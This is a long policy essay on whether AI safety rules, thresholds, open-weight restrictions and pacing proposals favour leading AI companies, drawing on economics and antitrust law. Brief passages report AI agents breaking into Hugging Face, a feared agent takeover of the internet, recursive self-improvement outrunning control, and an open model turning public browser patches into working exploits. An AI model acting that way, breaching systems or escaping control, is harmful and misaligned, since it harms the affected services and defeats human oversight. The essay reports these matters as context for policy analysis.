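Renting enough H100s for a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million, and for 10^25 about $14 million, if the chips reached 40 per cent of their peak speed and rented for $2 an hour each. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, the runs would cost about $35 million and $3.5 million five years later. Crowell & Moring cite projections of roughly 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

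Falling compute prices are a serious problem for a rule that uses a compute threshold alone, as the AI Act does, because they let smaller firms reach the threshold. Under the Act's preamble, small firms should have simpler ways to comply, and the Commission can raise the threshold, but a start-up planning a training run cannot count on either.

Cheaper chips matter much less where a developer must also exceed a financial threshold. A company with revenue of $50 million would still owe only light duties in California even if 10^26 FLOP cost next to nothing. Inflation does erode the revenue threshold, and the state laws, unlike Anthropic's proposal, do not adjust for it. But at 3 per cent a year, $500 million would take more than twenty years to lose half its value.

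Better algorithms and data reduce the compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that the compute needed halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At the eight-month rate, a developer could match one of today's 10^26 FLOP models with 10^25 FLOP in a little over two years.

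As chips get cheaper, more firms cross a fixed compute threshold. But better algorithms let a firm reach the same capability while staying below the threshold, which helps challengers and leaves more of the capable models without oversight. The usual complaint, that a fixed threshold will cover more small firms as a given capability gets cheaper to train, is therefore only partly right.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act tried to close part of this gap. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes a second class of covered models, made by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), with a compute cost threshold of only $5 million. The developer also had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so the clause would not have covered a start-up that only distilled a rival's model.

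### The cliff at $500 million

A growing firm also has to consider the loss of its exemption, because the full duties begin all at once. A developer with revenue of $501 million has much heavier duties than one with $499 million.

Suppose crossing the threshold costs a developer an extra $7 million a year, the full cost in the previous section's example. This is a high guess for SB 53, because the law does not require outside tests and a firm of that size would probably already employ safety staff. If half of each additional dollar of revenue is profit, the firm needs another $14 million of revenue to make up the cost. A company that doubles its revenue every year would grow by that much in about two weeks, while one growing at 10 per cent a year would need more than three months.

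Regulatory thresholds do change firms' behaviour in other industries. The economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found unusually many French firms with just under 50 employees, the size at which many labour rules begin. But while a French manufacturer can stay at 49 employees and remain profitable for decades, an AI developer that held its revenue at $499 million to save $7 million would soon fall behind competitors that kept growing.

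The EU's threshold is harder on small firms because it has no revenue test. A start-up whose final training run costs $14 million could face another $7 million in compliance costs for going slightly over 10^25 FLOP. Its total budget would be larger than the cost of that run, but it would still have good reason to stop training just below the threshold.

Some laws and bills give growing firms time to prepare. California's test uses the previous year's revenue, so a developer that first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes a large developer in 2027. The Illinois bill, in the version its Senate passed, does not require an annual audit until at least 90 days after a developer first qualifies. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment that Senator Rush offered in July, would allow 180 days. These delays make the change easier to manage but do not reduce the yearly cost.

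Crossing a threshold costs more as legislators attach more duties to it. California dropped mandatory audits, Illinois requires them every year, and Rush's amendment would add an independent evaluation at least every 120 days. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, described the Massachusetts plan as an attempt to set the most stringent state safeguards in the country. If each evaluation cost $1 million, three a year would cost a firm with $500 million in revenue 0.6 per cent of that revenue. Prior approval would cost far more, since a 90-day hold cost the larger firm in the earlier example $49 million. A firm facing such a cost might well delay crossing the threshold.

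### From compute to capabilities

Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may eventually need less compute, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense. It does not say whether the revenue and spending thresholds would remain. Small firms would stay exempt if they did, but if a capability test replaced them, a start-up with a sufficiently capable model would have the same duties as OpenAI.

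Amodei's July 2026 proposal for mandatory testing is closer to the second arrangement, because a start-up would lose its exemption once its model was good enough to compete with the leaders. Of all the threshold proposals, this is the best evidence for the critics, because the exemption would end just when it began to matter to Anthropic's business.

A capability threshold can also cost money for firms that turn out to be exempt, because those near the line would have to pay for tests to show that they were below it. A developer can estimate its FLOP before training, but it has to test the finished model to learn whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. SB 53 tells the officials who review its definitions to consider whether developers can work out their status before training, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A capability threshold does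 poorly on at least the first two criteria, while a compute threshold does well on both, though outsiders often have to estimate a developer's compute.

The safety case for a capability test is still strong, because exempting small firms adds little risk only while dangerous models are expensive to train. California's legislature said in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. If a model that cost $14 million to train could help someone build a biological weapon, few people would want to exempt its developer for the sake of competition.

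The EU already combines the two approaches. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as carrying systemic risk if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent to those of models above that threshold, and the number of business users is one of the factors it weighs. A developer above the threshold can argue to the Commission that its model does not carry systemic risk. A company with experienced lawyers and evaluators would have a better chance of winning that argument than a newcomer.

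### Who can move the line?

California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, after consulting industry, academics and the open-source community, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The Massachusetts bill gives the same advisory task to the attorney general. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold itself unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Anthropic proposes that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year, with advice from industry, academia and civil society, and with legal safeguards against too much discretion.

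Incumbents have more to gain from lowering a threshold than from creating the rule. A company that already complies pays nothing extra when a lower threshold brings in a smaller rival, so under Salop and Scheffman's condition it gains from any rise in price. It could also sincerely argue that the rival's models had become dangerous.

So far legislators have changed the thresholds to catch fewer companies. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) reported that legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold to answer the bill's opponents. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that New York's original bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power. The final version uses California's revenue test to identify large developers, which Morrison Foerster notes narrows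 the group with the heaviest duties. Well-funded start-ups with little revenue benefited most, since a company that had spent $100 million on training would have been a large developer under the original bill, whatever its revenue.

Legislators made both changes before the laws took effect, while the companies that expected to pay for compliance were still trying to keep firms, including themselves, from being covered. Once those companies are paying, they may want the laws to cover more firms. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027.

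## Why might safety rules weigh more on open-weight models?

A compute threshold treats developers alike if they train models of the same size. But a duty that only costs some money for a developer that sells access to its model may be impossible for one that publishes the weights. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot switch the model off, see what people do with it, choose who uses it, or stop anyone from removing its safeguards. It could obey a rule requiring any of these things only by not publishing the weights.

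### Duties that end at the download

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. Before training a very large model, a developer would have needed the means to carry out a "full shutdown", and opponents feared that this would outlaw open weights. But the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a full shutdown as stopping the training run, and stopping the model and its derivatives (copies and modified versions) where the developer controlled them. The developer would not have had to stop a copy on a stranger's computer, because it doesn't control that copy.

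The EU's AI Act goes further on paper, because it lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to withdraw or recall it. The developer of an open model could take down its own download page, but anyone who had already downloaded the model would still have it.

Anthropic's June 2026 framework suggests that an agency could, in extreme cases, make a developer restrict the use of models already on the market. Another option would bar a developer from releasing more models until it had corrected a violation. If the violation were a dangerous model whose weights were already public, the developer could never correct it, so this penalty, read literally, could permanently bar an open developer from releasing models. Anthropic also suggests that the agency might have to ask a court for these remedies, and a court might be more lenient. OpenAI's federal proposal from the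 same month is milder because its outside evaluator could not block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out.

A company that runs its model on its own servers can monitor use more easily, because it can record requests and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. SB 1047 told developers to take reasonable care that harm could be traced to the model that caused it, but only "to the extent reasonably possible", which gave open models some leeway. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), wants a legal duty to monitor models for behaviour that violates human intent. He is mainly concerned with what models do inside the laboratory, where an open developer could monitor them too. A duty to report incidents may even burden an open developer less. Anthropic's framework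 allows 15 days from when a developer discovers an incident, and a company that cannot see how people use its model will discover fewer incidents.

When the Trump administration restricted access to Fable 5, Anthropic could comply by withdrawing the model. It could not have complied if it had published the weights. New York's law avoids this conflict because its requirement that developers describe how they secure model weights applies only to unreleased weights.

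Safeguards are the hardest to reconcile with open release. A developer can train a model to refuse to help with a cyberattack, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusal out. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps* reports that anyone can download versions of leading Chinese models with the safeguards already removed. SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care to prevent a model and its derivatives from causing catastrophic harm. Unlike the shutdown clause, this requirement had no exception for copies outside their control. Thezvi's blog post *Guide to SB 1047* explains that the original developer stayed responsible for a version that someone else had modified with less than $10 million of computing power. If a developer's first violation led to harm, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the model's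 training compute cost. The bill covered only models whose compute cost more than $100 million, so the maximum was always above $10 million.

A test before release can also favour closed models without mentioning open weights. The test in Anthropic's framework is whether a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards in place. Suppose a closed model and an open one could both help someone make a biological weapon. The closed model's developer might pass by blocking such requests and watching for attempts to get round the block. The open model's developer would probably fail, because the evaluator would have to assume that some users would remove the block.

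### Which open models do the rules reach?

Most of the compute thresholds would not have covered the best-known open models. Epoch AI estimates that three Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, took between 4.2 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10^24. All four are below 10^25, the threshold in both the EU's Act and Anthropic's framework. Newer open models may be above it, and the capability-based tests that Amodei proposed in July 2026 could cover them regardless of training compute.

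The US government has so far asked less of developers of open models than of developers of closed ones. In the summer of 2026 it drew up a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models before release, and Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the scheme covered only closed models. The following week, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) described reported plans to include powerful open models. But in November The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* still described the exemption as a win for supporters of open weights such as Nvidia. Testing only closed models raises the incumbents' costs and not their rivals', the opposite of what the critics predicted.

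### The low-priced alternative

Closed developers have a commercial reason to care what happens to open models, because a cheap substitute limits what they can charge. Two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when customers buy access over the internet (summarised in Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). Typical ratios are lower, and the committees did not work out what it costs a company to run a downloaded model on its own machines.

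In August 2026, American users of OpenRouter, a US service that passes requests to many companies' models, sent 60 per cent of their tokens to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees thought router data could understate the use of open models, because it leaves out models that companies run on their own computers. It could also overstate their share, because a large company that uses only Claude or ChatGPT has little need for a router. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, built its own coding model on top of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model.

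Open models limit what closed developers can charge. Suppose a company uses AI to sort customer complaints, and each mistake costs it $2 to fix. An open model costs 1 cent a complaint and gets 10 per cent wrong, while a closed model gets 5 per cent wrong. The closed model's accuracy saves 10 cents a complaint, so the company will pay at most 11 cents a complaint for it. If open models improved and got only 7 per cent wrong, that limit would fall to 5 cents. If a rule held back new open models, and the company had to use one that got 15 per cent wrong, the limit would rise to 21 cents. A closed developer could therefore profit from a rule that only delayed open models, provided other closed developers did not undercut it.

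Epoch AI measures the delay as the time since the best closed model first reached the score that the best open model has now. The results below come from its *Open-weight models*.

| What the models had to do | Date published | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General capability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Reason about assembling IKEA furniture | September 2026 | about 7 months |
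| Cybersecurity tasks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month lag is an average since January 2026 and equals 8 points on Epoch's capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In April 2026 the open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, but their margins of error overlap. The gap is already small enough for many buyers to use open models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two newer open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that have driven Anthropic's growth.

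### Who would gain from restricting them?

Critics say closed developers would gain a great deal. In *Anthropic Armageddon*, a July 2026 opinion article in the Washington Examiner, Eric Miller compares Amodei to a drug company that designs an approval process too expensive for makers of generic medicines. He argues that only rich companies could afford independent tests, and that the loss of open models would force smaller firms to buy access from companies such as Anthropic. The tests would cost little compared with a frontier training run. But a rule that no open model could pass would have the effect Miller describes even if the tests were free.

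How much closed developers would gain from safety rules depends on whose models the rules cover. Erickson's Townhall column names Meta as the most exposed competitor because of its open models. But Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, the leading model Meta released in April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service, and the strongest open models are now Chinese. If American law bound only American developers, buyers could switch to a Chinese model, and closed developers would gain little. They would profit much more from a rule that also kept Chinese models out of the American market.

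In a July statement published by Anthropic, Amodei rejected a ban on American businesses using Chinese open models. He wrote that it would do nothing about misuse, because the people he worries about are unlikely to run legitimate American businesses. He added that a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition", which he said had never been his goal. Mandatory testing might still have that effect, because American businesses would lose access to Chinese models if the law forbade untested models and Chinese developers did not submit theirs.

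### Why release is different

The safety argument starts from the fact that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. If a closed model proves more dangerous than its tests suggested, its developer can withdraw it the same day. Copies of an open model keep working, so a mistaken release can do far more damage than a mistaken delay of a few months. The companies that signed Microsoft's open letter in defence of open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), acknowledge that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

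In October 2026 researchers at Epoch AI gave the open-weight model GLM 5.3 the fixes for security flaws in the Firefox browser. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A closed model might be able to do the same, but its developer could refuse the request or notice the pattern of requests.

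The letter's signatories reply that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to find flaws first, and that outsiders can study an open model and improve its safeguards. They add that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that relying on a few providers creates a few points of failure. Amodei doubts that attack and defence are so evenly matched, especially in biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Both arguments could be right, the signatories' about software, where a defender can sometimes fix a flaw in days, and Amodei's about viruses.

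The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the federal exemption by arguing that open and closed models have different life cycles, so the same checks would create paperwork without giving equal protection. But that difference is also the best reason to test an open model before release, because nobody can act on a bad result afterwards.

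The weakest point in the safety case is that American rules would not stop Chinese releases. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, and hopes China would agree because it also has reason to fear biological weapons. Without China's agreement, the United States would give up some cheap domestic models, and anyone who wanted a dangerous model could still download one. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) finds Anthropic's security concerns credible, but thinks restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers.

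### What the companies have said

None of the leading American companies publicly supports a ban on open weights. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, OpenAI and many others signed an open letter, dated 24 July 2026, urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to base protections on demonstrated harms. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traced the letter to the release of Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as American frontier models. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign.

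In his statement three days later, Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that they strengthen competition for at least some uses. He disagreed with what the letter said about safeguards and defence. He wants mandatory tests to settle whether open models carry extra risk, and he mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio that might make them safer.

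OpenAI's position is less clear. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI said then that it wanted open models to exist within a national framework, but did not explain how that would work. In September Lehane wrote that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name". He would apply the duties to a handful of well-resourced laboratories, and noted that most open models compete on cost, control and response speed rather than at the frontier. An open model that did reach the frontier would presumably face the same duties as GPT-6 Astra.

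### Copying a model through its answers

Closed developers also want governments to act against distillation of their models, but distillation is separate from releasing weights. A company can distil a rival's model and keep the result closed, or train a model from scratch and publish its weights.

Anthropic's framework asks governments to create channels for developers to report distillation attacks to an agency and to each other. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (April 2026) cited unauthorised distillation among its concerns about Chinese models. Amodei says that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. If he is right, stopping it would leave open models further behind, and closed developers could charge more. Anthropic's commercial interest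 is therefore plainer here than in its proposal for safety tests. The complaint may still be fair, since a company that distils a rival's model avoids much of the cost of developing its own, and governments grant patents to address a similar problem.

The letter's signatories defend distillation as a common and legitimate technique, but want targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying. Amodei says he agrees with that approach. Advocates of open models told Axios that if officials treat distillation as theft, they could end up restricting open models that involved no copying.

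### The advocates' own interests

Stigler observed that butter producers would like more bread, and chip companies would like more free AI models for the same reason. If thousands of firms run their own models, Nvidia can sell to all of them instead of depending on a few large developers. The Straits Times notes that the policies Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has urged on Washington would benefit the company. Nvidia also owns Hugging Face, the main site from which people download open models. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computers that customers can run them on.

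Meta earns its money from advertising, so a free model that takes sales from OpenAI costs it little. Andreessen Horowitz, which also signed the letter, backs start-ups that would rather not pay the prices of frontier models. Google and OpenAI have interests on both sides, because they sell access to their best models and publish the weights of weaker ones. They could support the letter without putting their most profitable products at much risk, as long as the open models remained weaker.

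## Would a mandated slowdown protect the leading companies?

Most of the rules described so far would leave a developer free to improve its models as fast as it likes once it has paid for the tests and reports. A mandated slowdown would limit that speed. Amodei (2026) argued for one in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI models were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to control the results. He also feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he did not explain how he arrived at this forecast.

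Amodei hoped to give safety research a year or two to catch up while companies continued training models. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this even if others did not. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, especially China. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, he suggested that the limits could apply to training compute, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. Such agreements between rivals may break antitrust law, so he asked in a footnote for "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions".

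Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman had already said in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Altman endorsed the essay within hours and promised that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis backed a variation of the plan, as Miller (2026) noted in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* responds with Stigler's argument, made fifty years earlier, that industries seek regulation that benefits them.

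Amodei published a second part on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. It sets out five principles for legislation, which would cover companies at or near the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026):

- A company would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it and before using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
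- A government agency, or an outside body it approved, would test and audit models, and the agency could block those that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access close to that of employees.
- A company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the agency could extend the wait.
- Safety and security standards would rise with a model's abilities, and the agency could stop the training or deployment of a model that fell short.

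Amodei still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence, AI too powerful for people to control. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports Casar's view that slowing down is not enough. Amodei also answered Sacks's objection about product liability, writing that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes this passage and agrees with it.

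### A race for a fixed prize

Sacks had also accused the companies of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to produce less, or charge more, than they would acting alone. Its members gain by holding back together and don't need a rival's costs to rise, whereas the large coal mines gained from higher wages because those wages hurt small mines more.

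Il Foglio calls Amodei's plan "the classic model of raising rivals' costs", because a burden Anthropic takes on alone becomes an advantage only if the state extends it to others. That description fits the embedded evaluators. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. The annual payment of $200 million is about 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its August rate, but would be 40 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $500 million. A smaller company would presumably need a smaller team, though not one a hundred times smaller. A limit on pace raises profits in a different way, as a simple race shows.

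Suppose two firms are racing to build the next generation of models. The winner will earn $40 billion, before counting what it spent on the race, and the loser will earn nothing. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If one firm spends x and the other spends y, the first expects a profit, in billions of dollars, of

π = 40·x / (x + y) − x

The race is in equilibrium when both firms spend $10 billion, because neither can then do better by spending more or less. Each has an expected profit of $10 billion, which is half of the $40 billion prize less its own spending. Their combined spending equals half the prize. With five firms, each would spend $6.4 billion and expect a profit of only $1.6 billion, and their combined spending would equal 80 per cent of the prize.

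| A spends | B spends | A's chance of winning | A's expected profit | B's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 billion | 50% | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| $5 billion | $10 billion | 33% | $8.3 billion | $16.7 billion |
| $10 billion | $5 billion | 67% | $16.7 billion | $8.3 billion |
| $5 billion | $5 billion | 50% | $15 billion | $15 billion |

If both firms cut their spending from $10 billion to $5 billion, each has the same chance of winning as before and expects to make $5 billion more. But each would make even more by spending $10 billion while the other spent $5 billion, and would lose by cutting alone. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A law that capped both firms' spending at $5 billion would solve it.

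Sacks told the companies to slow down without waiting for Washington, but on these numbers either would lose by doing so alone. The companies have described the same pressure. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without them, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. Anthropic warned investors before its listing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", in a filing quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Sacks thinks caution is still in a company's interest, because a damaging cyberattack would expose it to huge lawsuits and customers want predictable models. If he is right, a firm that slows down alone loses less than the table suggests, and may lose nothing.

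The example may overstate how much the firms gain from the cap, because it treats the prize as fixed. Spending on the race also improves the winning model, and a weaker or later model earns less. If the cap reduced the prize to $30 billion, each firm would expect a profit of $10 billion, the same as without the cap. Buyers would wait longer for better models, and firms would have less reason to cut prices. But if racing makes a catastrophe more likely, a slower race benefits everyone, including people who never buy the product. A common limit can therefore be worth having even if it raises the companies' profits.

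Cigarette makers asked for an arrangement of this kind in 1969, when Congress was considering restrictions on their advertising. They offered to take their commercials off television and radio together if Congress protected them from antitrust law. Congress instead banned the commercials from January 1971, and the companies spent less on advertising that year. The ban also ended the free anti-smoking messages that stations had been broadcasting to balance the commercials, so it did less for public health than it might have. It did not freeze the ranking of brands. In the mid-1970s Marlboro overtook Winston as the country's best-selling cigarette.

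### Leaders and followers

Unlike the two firms in the example, AI companies start at different levels. Suppose a leader scores 160 on an index like Epoch AI's and gains 16 points a year. A follower scores 152 and gains 24 points a year, because copying a known method is easier than finding a new one. Without any limit, the follower catches up in a year.

If a law slows only the leader, to 12 points a year, the follower catches up in eight months. Anthropic made the same point in June about pausing alone, which it said "would change who the front-runner is". If the law holds both firms to 12 points a year, the gap stays at 8 points and the follower never catches up. The follower is then eight months behind instead of six, because both firms are moving more slowly.

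A limit set at a certain level of ability stops the leader first. Suppose no company may go beyond a score of 164 without safeguards that do not exist yet, and the leader reaches that score after three months and the follower after six. If each must then wait six months, the leader keeps its three-month lead. If the rule instead lets everyone move on when the first good safeguards appear, say in month nine, both resume together and the leader loses its lead. But if the leader developed the safeguards itself and kept them secret, the follower could be stuck at 164 for a long time. The rule's competitive effect would therefore depend largely on whether companies had to share their safety methods.

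Amodei wrote in a September essay that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This is the critics' best evidence in the essay. His argument that a careful company should not have to lose its business to a careless one is reasonable, but a limit that preserves the leaders' commercial advantage also prevents anyone else from taking it. Karpf's complaint that Amodei's company is winning the race applies most strongly here.

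A competitor that the law does not reach would change the result. If a third firm joined the race for $40 billion and there were no cap, each firm would spend about $8.9 billion, have a one-in-three chance of winning and expect a profit of $4.4 billion. If the law capped the first two firms at $5 billion each, the third would do best by raising its spending to $10 billion, which would give it an even chance of winning and an expected profit of $10 billion. The capped firms would expect $5 billion each, up from $4.4 billion. If the third firm were Chinese, an American cap would therefore improve its chance of winning and do little for American companies' profits.

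Amodei therefore combines the slowdown with chip export controls, tighter security and action against distillation, which would raise Chinese developers' costs. Together these measures would protect the leading American companies much better than a slowdown alone. The New Indian Express sees a tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It cites a model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the outcome depends on the gap between the countries, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology, and the chance that there is a prize at all. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. The model suggests that the laggard would stop sprinting if it feared a catastrophe more, but not if its chip supply were cut. The newspaper adds that outsiders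 can count missiles by satellite but cannot tell whether a data centre is training a successor model or answering users' questions.

### What the waiting period would do

The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is the most specific limit on pace in Amodei's second essay, but it would delay research by less than that. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A company with no AI help for 90 days would therefore do about half its usual work and fall about 45 days behind. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could still use the company's older models. If AI one day made research ten times as fast, the loss could reach 81 days, so the rule would slow research more as the danger Amodei describes grew.

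By the same arithmetic, the wait would delay a follower less. If a follower's models made its research only one and a half times as fast, it would lose at most 30 days with each new generation and gain up to 15 days on the leader. Sacks pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic claim to be pulling ahead because of recursive self-improvement. If they are, the wait would slow the process that is putting them ahead.

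The effect on rivals also depends on which models the rule covers. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait for its own models when they raise the best performance available. If the law used the same test, a follower whose model fell just short of the frontier would not have to wait. Mynavi News describes the legislative version as covering frontier models whose abilities have risen substantially. If that means a rise over the company's own previous model, followers would have to wait as well, perhaps more often than the leader, because a company that is catching up makes bigger jumps. The law would also need to specify whether a rival that buys access to a new model could use it for research while its maker waited.

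The wait would not cap spending. A company could still use its computers to serve customers or run experiments with older models, so it would save little compared with the two firms in the race. The limit on training compute that Amodei brought up in September would come much closer to the cap in that example, so it deserves more suspicion.

Like the limit at a score of 164, the power to stop a model that lacks adequate safeguards would stop the leading companies first. Later companies would at least know what evidence the agency had accepted, as the later device makers in Stern's study did. The first three principles would add ordinary compliance costs for every company near the frontier.

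### Agreements, waivers and laws

Sacks also told the two companies that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". That agreement would be legally risky in the United States because Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But courts condemn a few kinds without considering any justification, and these usually include agreements among competitors to limit output.

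Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks that a court could treat a joint pause as illegal in itself, and that safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, calling it an attack on the Sherman Act itself. Felstead finds little legal risk if each company decides for itself, more if each signs a contract with a common auditor whose tests trigger the pauses, and the most if the companies make a formal agreement. The commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pause work are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that an agreement existed. A company that lost such a case would have to pay three times the damage it had caused.

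The exceptions in current antitrust law would not help much. Until late 2024, federal guidelines presumed that many collaborations were lawful if the participants together had no more than 20 per cent of the market. The technology think tank ITIF asks for that presumption back in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), but OpenAI and Anthropic together would be far above the limit. The law firm Holland & Knight says a law on joint research ventures gives only partial protection. It thinks a court would view companies more favourably if they funded safety research together while each set its own timetable.

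Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute, because a company that obeys a legal order is not conspiring with its rivals. A waiver would also solve the legal problem, but it would let the companies choose the pace, while a statute would leave that choice to Congress or an agency. By Peltzman's reasoning, an official who needs voters' support would not give the industry everything a cartel would take. The request for a waiver is therefore better evidence for Sacks's view than the request for regulation. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse", and PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies also fear a waiver would strengthen the largest ones. Amodei did not include a waiver among the five principles he published in November.

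The companies may lawfully campaign together for a statute, even if they expect to profit from it. In the 1950s a group of eastern railroads paid for a publicity campaign against truckers, and the governor of Pennsylvania vetoed a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier loads. The truckers sued, and in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid people to seek laws from the government, whatever their motive.

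The Court applied the same rule in *Pennington*, its 1965 coal case. The large mines and the union had also persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a higher minimum wage for companies that sold coal to a federal power producer. The Court held that the lobbying was lawful even if they meant to drive out the small mines, but the Court did not protect a private agreement to impose union wages on other companies. Lawyers call the protection for lobbying the Noerr-Pennington doctrine.

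The Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects lobbying for a law, but not everything a group does to get it passed. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had together refused to take new cases until the city paid them more, even though they were seeking a change in the law. If OpenAI and Anthropic jointly withheld models to put pressure on Congress, they could lose too. The doctrine also does not protect sham petitions, in which a company uses the process itself to obstruct a competitor, for example by filing one baseless objection after another. A campaign for a pacing law that the companies want would not be a sham, even if they expected to profit from it. Opponents who think such a law would create a cartel would have to defeat it in Congress, because the Sherman Act would not let them challenge the lobbying.

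## Which rules have the companies supported and opposed?

AI companies have taken sides on more than a dozen rules since 2023. If the large developers mainly wanted to raise their rivals' costs, we would expect them to have supported rules that are expensive to follow, and only small firms to have opposed them.

The table lists the main positions of seven companies and Andreessen Horowitz. The last column includes requests for weaker terms, because companies seldom reject a safety bill outright.

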